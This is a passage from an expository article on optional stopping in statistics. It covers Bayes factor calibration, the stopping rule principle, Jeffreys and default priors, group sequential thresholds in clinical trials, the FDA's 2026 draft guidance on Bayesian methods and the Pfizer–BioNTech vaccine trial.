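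Calibration, like the 1/k limit, follows from adding up probabilities. Each possible record at which sampling stops with a Bayes factor of exactly c is c times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so all such records together are too. The stopping rule affects which records are included, but not the ratio.

Rouder was replying to two papers, by Yu and colleagues and by Sanborn and Hills, which had found that optional stopping changes how often a Bayes factor favours the wrong hypothesis. He thought they had asked a frequentist question. As Etz explains in *Sunday Bayes*, the critics fixed which hypothesis was true and counted how often each Bayes factor appeared, while Rouder looked at results with a given Bayes factor and counted how often each hypothesis was true. Both calculations are correct, but a regulator who wants to know how many useless drugs will pass has good reason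 to ask the critics' question.

Calibration also depends on the prior matching the process that produces true and false hypotheses. Rouder's simulation guaranteed this by making each hypothesis true in half the experiments. If the null hypothesis were true nine times in ten but researchers still assumed even odds, they would calculate that a null with a Bayes factor of 10 against it had a 9 per cent chance of being true. It would be true in 47 per cent of such cases.

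The guarantee can also fail if neither hypothesis is true. In an example like one by Sanborn and Hills, Rouder compared an effect of 0.2 with an effect of −0.2 when the real effect was zero. A sampler who stopped at 10 to 1 in favour of the positive effect, or after 80 observations, reached those odds twice as often as 10 to 1 in favour of the negative effect. With enough data, such a sampler will always reach the target odds. Rouder replied that odds between two badly wrong hypotheses contain no useful information, whatever the stopping rule.

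The third claim, that error rates are limited, answers Armitage's objection. If the null hypothesis specifies the probability of every outcome, a researcher who rejects it only when the Bayes factor reaches 1/α will have a Type I error rate of at most α under any stopping rule. This frequentist guarantee requires a threshold of 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent. Someone who rejects at a Bayes factor of 3 doesn't get this 5 per cent limit, although their posterior odds are just as independent of the stopping rule and just as well calibrated.

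Hendriksen and colleagues think that how much each claim matters depends on the purpose of the study. In exploratory work, where nobody may know exactly why sampling stopped, unchanged odds and calibration are useful minimum requirements. In a trial that decides whether a drug goes on sale, they expect most researchers to want limits on error that don't depend on a prior chosen partly for convenience. Bayes factors don't always provide such limits when the null hypothesis covers many parameter values, because the guarantee may then hold only on average over the prior.

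## When the stopping rule matters to a Bayesian

The stopping rule cancels out of Bayes's theorem if the decision to stop depends on the parameter only through the recorded data and the prior does not depend on the rule. Either condition can fail, and some philosophers argue that the rule can matter even when both hold.

### Stopping on knowledge that is not in the data

A stopping rule that meets the first condition is called noninformative. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, defines this formally by giving the stopping process its own parameter φ. The chance of stopping may depend on φ and the data but not on θ, every combination of θ and φ must be possible, and the prior must treat θ and φ as independent. The last requirement rules out indirect evidence about θ. For example, if hurried experimenters tend to work with biased coins, a sign of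 haste is evidence of bias, even though haste doesn't affect the tosses.

A stopping rule can be informative for one person and not for another. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) gives the example of a drug company scientist who tests a drug until the data favour it to a chosen degree or the money runs out. The rule is noninformative for her because it refers only to the data. But a regulator may suspect that she ran an unreported pilot study and would have risked such a rule only if the pilot had gone badly. For the regulator, her choice of rule is then evidence about the drug.

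The choice of stopping rule can greatly change the evidence from the coin record. Suppose a reader thinks that the experimenter first tossed the coin ten times in private, and would have chosen the third-tail plan, with its smaller p-value, only after five heads or fewer. A fair coin gives five heads or fewer 62 per cent of the time, and a coin with θ = 3/4 only 8 per cent. The likelihood ratio of 4.8 in favour of θ = 3/4 then falls to 0.6, which slightly favours the fair coin. If the reader instead gives equal probability to this case and to one in which there was no pilot and the experimenter always uses the third-tail plan, the ratio is 3.2.

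### Stopping to persuade

A reader's suspicion that the experimenter stopped at a moment chosen to persuade need not change the strength of the evidence. In Savage's urn example, the sampler wants to show that the urn is mostly red and stops on drawing three more red balls than black. The draws favour the mostly red urn by a factor of 27, whatever the sampler's motive. This holds even if the sampler would have kept quiet about a failure, because the decision to publish would also have depended only on the draws.

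The stopping rule matters if the sampler abandoned earlier attempts and started again without reporting them. Suppose the sampler was willing to start again as often as necessary, and let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that the first successful attempt produces a particular record is the probability of that record divided by s. Each successful record is 27 times as probable if the urn is mostly red, so s is also 27 times as large. The two factors cancel, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record provides no evidence about the urn. If the sampler would have allowed only one fresh start, the ratio is about 14.

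A Bayesian who suspects that an experimenter is trying to persuade them therefore has good reason to ask whether any data are missing. If none are, their remaining protection is the prior.

### Flat priors and foregone conclusions

Armitage's objection is strongest when the prior for a normal mean is flat over the whole number line, a common way to express ignorance. If the observations have variance 1, the posterior after n observations is normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/n. Its central 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. By the law of the iterated logarithm, someone who samples until this interval excludes zero will eventually succeed with probability 1, even if the mean is zero. The same is true of a 99.9 per cent interval.

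This flat prior is not a genuine probability distribution. If every stretch of length one on the line has the same probability, that probability must be zero, because there are infinitely many stretches and the total can't exceed 1. But the whole line must have probability 1, and zeros add up to 0. The prior therefore violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of separate possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities. Statisticians call a prior like this improper.

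A foregone conclusion is one that an experiment is certain to support, whatever the truth. Fletcher credits Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (1996), who built on work by Savage and others, with showing that a Bayesian with a countably additive prior avoids such conclusions. This is because the posterior probability of a hypothesis, averaged over all the outcomes the Bayesian thinks possible, equals its prior probability. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 10 per cent and a sampler wants to raise it to 90 per cent. The chance of success is at most one in nine, because otherwise the average would exceed 10 per cent. In general, the chance of ever multiplying a probability p by k is at most 1/k. If the hypothesis is false, the chance is at most (1/k − p)/(1 − p), which here is 1.2 per cent.

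With an improper prior, this reasoning can fail even for a single observation. One example is the claim that the observation x lies closer to zero than the true mean μ. For every μ, this claim has probability below one half, because errors are equally likely in both directions and a large enough error towards zero puts x farther from zero than μ, on the other side. But once x is known, a flat prior, which is improper, gives a posterior for μ centred on x, and by the same argument the claim now has probability above one half. Someone with this prior will therefore judge the claim less likely than not before seeing x and more likely than not afterwards, whatever x is.

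Replacing the flat prior with a proper one, whose total probability is 1, removes this certainty. Under a smooth proper prior, such as the normal prior with variance 1, a determined sampler can still always continue until the interval excludes zero. But if the true mean is drawn from that prior, the interval contains it 95 per cent of the time, even with this stopping rule.

Anyone who thinks the mean may be exactly zero needs to give zero a positive prior probability, and the 1/k limit on misleading Bayes factors then applies again.

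These limits protect only people who hold the prior in question. An onlooker who gives zero a probability of one half should be at least 50 per cent sure that an investigator with the normal prior will report an interval that misses the true mean. The onlooker should therefore work from the data rather than adopt the investigator's posterior. Andrew Backe proposed in 1999 that Bayesians should avoid such stopping rules when they plan experiments. Fletcher objects that this does not help someone interpreting an experiment that has already used one.

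### Priors that depend on the sampling plan

The second condition for cancellation fails when a formal rule assigns a different prior to each sampling plan. Jeffreys proposed the best-known rule, which makes the prior density at θ proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Fisher information is an average over the sample space, and it measures how precisely the experiment can be expected to locate θ if that is the true value.

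Each toss of the coin contributes 1/(θ(1 − θ)) to the Fisher information. The number of tosses is the same for every θ under the twelve-toss plan, but under the third-tail plan it averages 3/(1 − θ), which is 6 for a fair coin and 30 if θ = 0.9. The third-tail plan is therefore expected to measure large values of θ more precisely, so Jeffreys's rule gives those values more weight under that plan. In the table, Beta(a, b) is the distribution with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

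| | Twelve tosses | Toss until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 12/(θ(1 − θ)) | 3/(θ(1 − θ)²) |
| Jeffreys's prior | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 0), which is improper |
| Posterior after 9 heads and 3 tails | Beta(9.5, 3.5) | Beta(9.5, 3) |
| Posterior probability that θ is 1/2 or less | 0.039 | 0.025 |

The same tosses now count more heavily against a fair coin under the third-tail plan, as they do with p-values, but the gap is smaller. It is equivalent to half a tail, so it would hardly matter in a long record of tosses.

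Objective Bayesians, who want priors that don't depend on who is doing the analysis, accept this breach of the likelihood principle. They include James Berger, who defended the principle in his book with Wolpert. They see the prior as a neutral starting point for a particular experiment, and what counts as neutral may reasonably depend on what the experiment can measure. Jeffreys's rule also gives consistent answers when the analyst switches to another scale, such as the odds of heads, whereas a prior that is flat for θ is not flat for the odds. The resulting intervals usually have close to their stated coverage over repeated experiments.

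A subjective Bayesian will answer that the probability that a coin is biased can't depend on when someone plans to stop tossing it. Jeffreys's prior is also hard to accept as a description of belief. Under the twelve-toss plan, it gives 12.8 per cent probability to values of θ within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and only 1.3 per cent to values within 0.01 of 1/2.

Ann and Ben never agreed on a stopping rule, so Jeffreys's rule gives them no prior. The rule can also produce an improper prior, which can't be used for the alternative in a test because multiplying it by ten leaves the posterior unchanged but makes the Bayes factor ten times as large. Under the twelve-toss plan, Jeffreys's prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.08 against the fair coin. Under the third-tail plan the prior is improper, so the Bayes factor has no definite value.

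### Rouder's simulation with default priors

Rouder showed by simulation that posterior odds remain calibrated under optional stopping, but in his simulation the prior matched the process that generated the effects. Advocates of Bayesian tests in psychology mostly recommend default priors, which need not reflect anyone's beliefs. De Heide and Grünwald (2018) criticize this practice in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, where they divide such priors into four kinds.

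| Kind of prior | Example | Under optional stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0: special priors for certain parameters that both hypotheses share | 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ | Odds are calibrated for every value of the parameter |
| Type I: proper priors that are the same for every design | a Cauchy distribution for the size of an effect | Odds are calibrated only on average over the prior |
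| Type II: proper priors that depend on the design | Jeffreys's prior for a planned number of tosses | Nobody can run Rouder's check |
| Type III: priors whose form depends on the stopping rule and may be improper | Jeffreys's prior for tossing until a fixed number of heads | Nobody can run Rouder's check |

The check fails for Types II and III because it begins by drawing a parameter from the prior, which isn't fixed until the experiment has stopped.

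For Type I, de Heide and Grünwald simulated a test of whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from 1 metre, using the Cauchy prior. When they drew the effect from that prior, as Rouder had, the odds were calibrated with or without optional stopping. They then fixed the average under the new fertiliser at 1.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and ran the simulation 20,000 times under each hypothesis. With ten observations per experiment, the stated odds were somewhat inaccurate. When the researcher sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations, the odds at early stops considerably overstated the evidence for an effect. Other effect values gave similar results.

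A simpler version of the test, in which the standard deviation is known and the effect has a normal prior with variance 1, shows the size of the error. Suppose half of all experiments have no effect and the other half have an effect of 0.3. Among experiments that stop when the stated odds in favour of an effect are exactly 10 to 1, the true odds are:

| Observations when sampling stopped | True odds in favour of an effect |
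|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 25 | 11.8 to 1 |

Effects of around one standard deviation are typical under the prior, so an extreme early result counts as evidence of a large effect. If the real effect is only 0.3 standard deviations, such a result is mostly luck, and experiments with no effect produce it almost as often.

Someone who believes the prior can reply that the errors balance out. If the real effect were 1.5, stopping after two observations with stated odds of 10 to 1 would mean true odds of 26 to 1. This fully answers a subjective Bayesian, but de Heide and Grünwald doubt that many users of the Cauchy prior believe it. For maize that normally grows to 2 metres, the prior gives a probability of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertiliser adds at least another 6 metres. They conclude that default priors are tools and should come with instructions about which inferences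 they suit.

### Null hypotheses that cover many values

A Bayes factor also stops limiting false positives when the null hypothesis is composite. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the coin does not favour heads, so θ can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the alternative is that θ is above 1/2, with a flat prior on each range. Nine heads and three tails give a Bayes factor of 20.7 against this null hypothesis, but only 2.7 against an exactly fair coin, because the data are very improbable under most values of θ below 1/2.

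The false positive limit does not apply here. Under that limit, a coin that satisfies the null hypothesis would reach a factor of 20 at most 5 per cent of the time. But one fair coin in 16 starts with four heads, which gives a factor of 31. If tossing continues indefinitely, a fair coin is certain to reach 20, or any other threshold, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

The 5 per cent limit still holds on average over the values of θ from 0 to 1/2, most of which almost never produce a misleading result. Hendriksen and colleagues call this guarantee semi-frequentist because it combines a frequentist error rate with an average over a prior. It does little to reassure a regulator who fears that a drug is exactly as good as a placebo.

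The Bayesian t-test, which tests whether a normal mean is zero when the standard deviation σ is unknown, is an exception. The null hypothesis covers every value of σ, but with the prior 1/σ the Bayes factor doesn't change if we convert all the measurements from metres to feet. Its distribution under the null hypothesis is therefore the same for every σ, so a limit that holds on average over σ also holds for each value. The stopping rule must not depend on the units either. Hendriksen and colleagues allow a researcher to stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared observations reaches 20.

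### Measures of confirmation that include the stopping rule

Even with a fixed prior and a noninformative stopping rule, the rule can matter to a Bayesian, depending on how they measure the support that data give a hypothesis. According to Fletcher, Daniel Steel pointed out in 2003 that the rule is irrelevant if the measure depends only on the prior and posterior probabilities. Some measures also depend on the probability of the data, which the stopping rule affects. Rudolf Carnap's, for example, multiplies the rise in the probability of the hypothesis by the probability of the data.

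With a flat prior, a record of nine heads and three tails raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.954. The probability of that record is 1/13 if the plan was to toss twelve times and 1/52 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Carnap's measure multiplies the increase by the probability of the record, so it is 0.035 under the first plan and 0.009 under the second.

Carnap's measure makes stopping rules matter, but not in the way frequentists want. Judged by p-values, the record is stronger evidence against a fair coin under the third-tail plan, but judged by Carnap's measure, it is weaker evidence under that plan. The difference in Carnap's measure also disappears if the report lists the tosses in order, because the exact sequence has the same probability under both plans. It seems wrong for the strength of the evidence to depend on whether the report includes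 an irrelevant detail.

*Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024) compares six measures of confirmation. Noninformative stopping rules never affect the difference between posterior and prior, the logarithm of their ratio, or the log-likelihood measure, but they sometimes affect Carnap's measure and two others. The paper concludes that the unaffected measures are better.

### A regulator's reason to penalise a stopping rule

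A Bayesian choosing an experiment has to consider every outcome it might produce. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *Persistent Experimenters, Stopping Rules, and Statistical Inference*, argues that the full set of possible outcomes is therefore relevant to both Bayesian and classical statistics, although only classical inference still uses it once the result is in. Gandenberger argues that the stopping rule can affect a Bayesian's decision even after the data have arrived.

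Suppose that a useless drug is followed by recovery in half of all patients and an effective one in three quarters, that one candidate drug in five is effective, and that approving a useless drug does as much harm as approving an effective one does good. A regulator who looks only at the data should approve a drug when they are at least four times as probable if it is effective. One company treats 12 patients per drug. Another, with ample funds, treats patients until the ratio reaches 4. Out of 500 candidates of each kind, the regulator would approve:

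| | 12 patients | Until the ratio reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs (out of 100) | 65 | 100 |
| Useless drugs (out of 400) | 29 | about 80 |
| Effective minus useless | 36 | about 20 |

Each approval is reasonable given the posterior odds, which are at least even. But the second company stops as soon as a drug barely qualifies, while a trial of 12 patients sometimes gives much stronger evidence. If the regulator ignores stopping rules, companies will choose the second design because it is more likely to win approval. The regulator can prevent this by announcing a higher threshold for such trials or refusing to consider them.

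Gandenberger proves that a policy of this kind maximises expected utility when the extra approvals of useless drugs, weighted by their prior odds and the harm they do, outweigh the extra approvals of effective ones. In the table, about 50 extra useless drugs outweigh 35 extra effective ones. The regulator must commit to the policy in advance, because once the second company's data have arrived, approving that drug is the better choice, and a company that expects the regulator to give in will ignore the threat. In practice, a regulator who deals with the same companies repeatedly has a reason to keep to the policy, to protect its reputation.

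Gandenberger thinks this explains whatever is plausible in the frequentist view of stopping rules. It may give a regulator or a journal editor a reason to refuse results from certain designs, but it gives none to someone reading an old paper, whose reaction will not affect how anyone designs an experiment. Mayo thinks the stopping rule matters to that reader too.

### Reliability without frequentist concepts

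Fletcher tries to support Mayo's conclusion without assuming that evidence consists of error probabilities. He calls an experiment confirmationally unreliable if it is likely to confirm a hypothesis when a rival is true, and he notes that this property is well defined for both Bayesian and classical measures.

In Fletcher's example, which adapts calculations by Steele, the proportion of white-eyed flies in a population is either 0.5 or 0.6. One researcher catches flies until the data favour 0.6 or she has seven flies. Another plans to catch only one. If the true proportion is 0.5, the first researcher has a 0.73 probability of ending with data that favour 0.6, and the second has a 0.5 probability. Yet if the first fly has white eyes, both stop with the same record, and by the stopping rule principle they have the same evidence. Fletcher argues that we should reject the principle if we think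 that confirmation requires a minimum reliability, or that equally confirming experiments can't differ too much in reliability.

He admits that he can't say exactly how much reliability to require, and he doesn't expect to convert committed supporters of the principle. He aims to show that they must deny that reliability has any bearing on confirmation. He agrees with Mayo and her co-author Michael Kruse that the main problem is the high error rates that can result from ignoring stopping rules, rather than the extreme case in which the sampler is certain to succeed.

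The fly example is persuasive if confirmation is a matter of yes or no, but much less so if it comes in degrees. When the researcher stops with data that favour 0.6, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.2, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 55. In the other 27 per cent of cases, the data favour the true value of 0.5 by a factor of at least 1.4. A sampler who wanted a factor of 20 in favour of 0.6 would succeed at most 5 per cent of the time. A Bayesian can therefore accept that reliability matters and say that the size of the likelihood ratio already reflects it, at least when both hypotheses are fixed in advance.

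## Interim analyses in clinical trials

Each extra patient in a clinical trial may get the worse treatment, so large trials usually have a committee of outside experts who examine the results while patients are still joining and can recommend stopping. Each examination is called an interim analysis. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would raise the false positive rate from 5 to 14 per cent over five analyses, so trialists agree on stricter thresholds in advance.

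### Thresholds for five looks

The thresholds apply to z, which here is the difference between the two treatments measured in standard errors. In a single test at the 5 per cent level, z must reach 1.96. In a group sequential design, the planners fix the number of looks and choose a threshold for each, so that the overall chance of a false positive is still 5 per cent. In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same threshold, higher than 1.96, at every look. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and then fall. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* give the values for five equally spaced looks; the two-sided p-values are in brackets.

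| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 (0.016) | 4.562 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 2.413 (0.016) | 3.226 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.634 (0.0084) |
| 4 | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.281 (0.023) |
| 5 | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.040 (0.041) |

The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at each look is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number, so the rule requires the same difference between the groups, summed over all patients so far, at every look. This avoids an oddity in an older rule, which required a z of 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the end. Under that rule, a drug could miss the threshold at the fourth look with a z of 2.9, do worse in the remaining patients, and then succeed with a z of 2.

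Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop a trial early than O'Brien and Fleming's does, but harder to succeed at the end. A trial that finishes with a z of 2.2 succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds but fails under Pocock's. Pocock later recommended against using his rule.

### Spending the error rate

Committees can't always meet exactly on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed that planners choose a curve showing how much of the permitted error rate the trial may have used by each stage. The most popular curve, for a false positive rate of 0.025 in the direction of benefit, is

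2 × (1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)),

where t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It gives thresholds similar to O'Brien and Fleming's.

The slides give the example of a survival trial that will end at 200 deaths. The committee first looks after 58 deaths, when t is 0.29 and the curve allows an error rate of 0.00003, which requires a z of 4.00. By the second look, at 110 deaths, the curve allows 0.0025 in total. A computer finds that the threshold at this look must be 2.81 for a useless drug to have a total chance of 0.0025 of succeeding at the first or second look. The same calculation at 200 deaths gives 1.97, so the final test is hardly stricter than if nobody had looked earlier.

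The number and timing of interim analyses need not be fixed in advance, but they must not depend on the results. If a committee sees a z-statistic just below the threshold and therefore arranges to meet again next month, the type I error rate is no longer guaranteed.

The choice of curve can decide whether a trial continues. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot, for stroke patients. The investigators planned to enrol 690 patients but stopped after the first interim analysis, at 174. The odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with thrombectomy, with a z of about 2.9, and their plan required a z of only 2.24 to stop at that point. The curve above would have required about 4.3, so under that rule the trial would have continued, with half of the new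 patients getting standard care alone.

### A result that passes one test and fails another

Ciolino and colleagues also simulated a trial of two treatments that each had a 30 per cent chance of success, with about 355 patients per group and five planned analyses. Around the second look, with 143 patients in each group, treatment had succeeded in 29 patients in one group and 45 in the other. They report a p-value of 0.042. The z-statistic is 2.16, or 2.03 with the usual correction for small counts.

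If the researchers had planned 143 patients per group and one test, they would have declared a difference. Under either sequential design they must continue, because the test statistic, 2.16, is below both critical values, 2.413 and 3.226. At the end of the trial, the full groups differ by 16 successes, which gives a p-value of 0.212.

A likelihoodist would object that the two plans produced the same data. Whatever the planners meant to do afterwards, those data are about ten times as probable if the success rates are 20 and 30 per cent as they are if both are 25 per cent. That ratio lies between Royall's benchmarks of 8 for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. If it is enough evidence in the smaller trial, it is hard to see why planning to enrol another 212 patients per group should weaken it.

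The thresholds also look uneven when we convert them into likelihood ratios. Suppose the treatment either does nothing or has the effect that a single test on all the patients would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting. A result exactly on the threshold favours that effect over no effect by these factors:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 138 |
| 2 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 18 | 29 |
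| 4 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 | 17 | 6 |

Measured by the likelihood ratio, O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires far more evidence at the first analysis than at the last, where a ratio below the level Royall called fairly strong is enough. Pocock's rule, which is less popular with trialists, comes closer to a constant standard of evidence.

The frequentist can point out that the simulated treatments were equally good, so the ratio of ten was misleading. The likelihoodist will reply that this happens at most one time in ten for a rival hypothesis named in advance, however often anyone looks at the data, and that a regulator who finds this too often should ask for a higher ratio at every look. There are also practical reasons for requiring strong results before stopping a trial early, since the staff may not yet be following the protocol properly and stopping leaves less information about side effects.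 A likelihoodist can accept these as reasons to continue the trial without agreeing that the evidence is weaker.

Some Bayesians think the sequential thresholds make trials run too long. In Gelman's *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), the biostatistician Frank Harrell says that a trial that stops at such a threshold has usually reached the right conclusion, but "you stop way, way too late".

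### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the Bayesian alternative in January 2026. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is non-binding advice for companies that want to base a trial's main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis. In trials with frequentist plans, the FDA almost always expects a false positive rate of at most 0.025, one-sided, across all the main outcomes. For a Bayesian trial, the usual criterion has the form

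Pr(d > a) > c.

Here d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the posterior probability required. The FDA describes three ways of choosing a and c.

The company can calibrate the criterion to the Type I error rate. To show that a drug beats its comparator, it sets a to 0 and chooses c to keep the overall false positive rate at 0.025, using algebra in simple cases and simulation in complicated ones. The FDA says this calibration may suit trials that use Bayesian methods to run complex adaptive designs, in which interim results can change the course of the trial, rather than to combine sources of information. It may also suit trials whose priors are meant to carry no information.

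With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the effect is positive is Φ(z), so the simulated trial with a z of 2.16 has a probability of 0.985 and passes the single-look threshold of 0.975. With five looks and Pocock's rule, calibration raises the threshold c to 0.992, and the trial fails again. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the thresholds at the five looks are 0.9999975, 0.9994, 0.996, 0.989 and 0.979. With this prior, the calibrated Bayesian trial and the group sequential trial have the same stopping rule.

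The FDA also allows a company to keep c fixed and use a sceptical prior, one that gives little probability to large effects. Suppose a trial has one interim analysis halfway through, and the prior is centred on zero and carries as much information as a sixth of the planned patients. Requiring a posterior probability of 0.975 at both the interim and final analyses is then equivalent to requiring a z of 2.26 at the first and 2.12 at the second, and the false positive rate is just under 0.025. The first threshold is higher because the prior pulls results towards zero more strongly when there are fewer data to outweigh it.

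The second approach is to interpret the posterior directly. If the probability that the drug works is 0.98, the probability that it doesn't is 0.02, and the FDA and the company decide whether that is small enough. This requires a prior that accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. The FDA considers this approach appropriate when the analysis borrows data from elsewhere. For example, the phase 3 analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection approved in 2022, incorporated the results of an earlier placebo-controlled trial.

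A simple example shows why the FDA separates borrowing from calibration. Suppose an earlier trial of 100 patients had a z of 2, a new one also has 100, and the analysis gives the old data full weight. The posterior probability then exceeds 0.975 if the new trial has a z above only 0.77, which happens 22 per cent of the time with an ineffective drug. To bring this rate back to 0.025, the threshold c has to rise to 0.997. The drug then succeeds only if the new trial's z is above 1.96, as it would have to be without the earlier data. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (Mariani, Golchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result that strict control of the error rate cancels the borrowing.

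The third approach bases the thresholds on benefits and losses. A company might raise the threshold a so that the benefit outweighs the drug's known risks, or choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. This is close to what Savage and Lindley recommended, but the FDA describes it in only a few general sentences.

The FDA also notes that the Bayesian false positive rate is conditional on a positive conclusion, whereas the frequentist rate is conditional on a true null hypothesis. A low rate of one kind therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other. For the regulator who judged trials of 12 patients, the frequentist rate is 29 out of 400 useless drugs, or 7 per cent, and the Bayesian rate is 29 out of 94 approvals, or 31 per cent.

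### Objections to the draft

The guidance was still a draft later in 2026, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Comments on it were mostly favorable. In *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that the drug makers' association PhRMA worried that the demands for justification could discourage companies from using even noninformative priors. The biotechnology association BIO wanted the FDA to say when it expects calibration and when calibration is optional. The AACR (2026), an association of cancer researchers, asked for the same, and for advice on setting posterior thresholds at interim and final analyses.

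The FDA wants success criteria for every decision point, but it explains how those criteria should relate to one another only for calibrated trials. The drug company EMD Serono suggested that companies running uncalibrated trials should also state in advance how many times they expect to analyze the data. Under the stopping rule principle, that number is irrelevant to the evidence in the data, so a regulator who asks for it needs some other reason.

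The statisticians Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming (of the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds), Holly Janes and Lori Dodd raised objections in the medical journal JAMA. Gelman's *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) quotes their concerns that Bayesian methods can give up the benefits of randomisation, lose objectivity by using a company's own prior, and rest on assumptions that nobody can check. Gelman rejects the first concern because the likelihood still comes from the randomised comparison. He accepts that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior and recommends showing the results with and without the prior.

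Mayo objected to the FDA's wording in a comment under a blog post by Witold Więcek (2026). She proposed replacing the "chance" that a drug is ineffective with a "state of belief" that it is ineffective. If the prior describes someone's beliefs, the 0.02 does too, and companies and regulators may not share those beliefs.

### The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial

The 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine used a calibrated Bayesian rule. Half of the volunteers got the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers counted cases of the disease. The protocol defined success as a high posterior probability that the vaccine reduced the risk by more than 30 per cent. The required probability was 0.995 at the interim analyses, planned after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, and 0.986 at the final analysis, planned after 164. The prior carried less information than two cases would. The planners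 chose the thresholds so that a vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30 per cent would be declared successful at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

Success meant that vaccinated people accounted for at most 6 of the first 32 cases, 15 of 62, 25 of 92, 35 of 120 or 53 of 164. After discussion with the FDA, the companies later dropped the analysis at 32 cases and first examined the results at 94.

If 27 of 92 cases had been among vaccinated people, the posterior probability would have been 0.99 and the trial would have continued. If 53 of 164 had been, the probability would also have been 0.99, but the trial would have succeeded. The choice of method made no difference to the actual result. The final analysis included 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. This split is more than 10²⁶ times as probable if the efficacy is 95 per cent as it is if the efficacy is 30 per cent.

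### Safeguard or surrender

Frequentists see calibration as a safeguard because the FDA then knows how often a useless product would pass, whatever prior the company chose and however often it looked at the data. Harrell considers calibration a mistake. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) reports Harrell's argument that "wedding" Bayesian decisions to error rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works.

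Calibration removes the main practical advantage that Bayesians claim for interim analyses. A researcher who uses a calibrated rule must still decide in advance how often to look, and more looks require a higher threshold. But calibration doesn't change the posterior probability. When 27 of 92 cases are in the vaccine group, the probability is 0.99 under any schedule of looks, and only the probability required for success depends on the schedule. A Bayesian can accept this as a rule for making decisions, and Gandenberger's argument about companies that exploit a lenient regulator gives a reason to do so. Under that argument, however, the threshold would depend on the harm from bad approvals, and would produce an error rate of 0.025 only by coincidence.

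Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, defend the FDA's division. With a noninformative prior, a Bayesian analysis works much like a frequentist one, so they see no compelling reason to abandon error control. With substantial prior information, the assumption that the drug has no effect may conflict with what people already know, and the error rate calculated under that assumption is less meaningful. This argument is reasonable for Rebyota, which had an earlier trial, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, who most wants protection when the prior information turns out to be wrong.

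Harrell's *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) attributes the problem of repeated tests to claims that are too easy to satisfy. If a drug has to show an effect larger than some worthwhile amount *a*, and its true effect is zero, more data will tend to count against it, so a persistent company is no longer certain to succeed. But a company whose drug has an effect of exactly *a* is in the same position as the sampler at the 169th observation. Repeated looks therefore still matter, though mistakenly approving a barely worthwhile drug does less harm than approving a useless one.

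Mariani and colleagues suggest reporting two thresholds at each look, one that reproduces the frequentist test exactly and one that uses data from earlier trials. They illustrate this with a planned trial of shorter treatments to prevent tuberculosis. Their simulations show that the borrowed data have most influence at the first looks, when the trial has few patients of its own, unless the planners limit the borrowing at those looks. The FDA likewise warns that early interim analyses are more sensitive to the prior. If a drug passed only the threshold that uses earlier data at an early look, a committee would know that the case for stopping depended on the earlier trials.

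## Tests that remain valid whenever sampling stops

Group sequential designs let a committee look at a trial's results early, but the committee must not add a look because of what it has seen. Frequentists have also developed tests without this restriction. Researchers using them can look at the data as often as they like, stop for any reason, or continue after a disappointing result, and the false positive rate stays within its limit.

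### From Wald to Robbins

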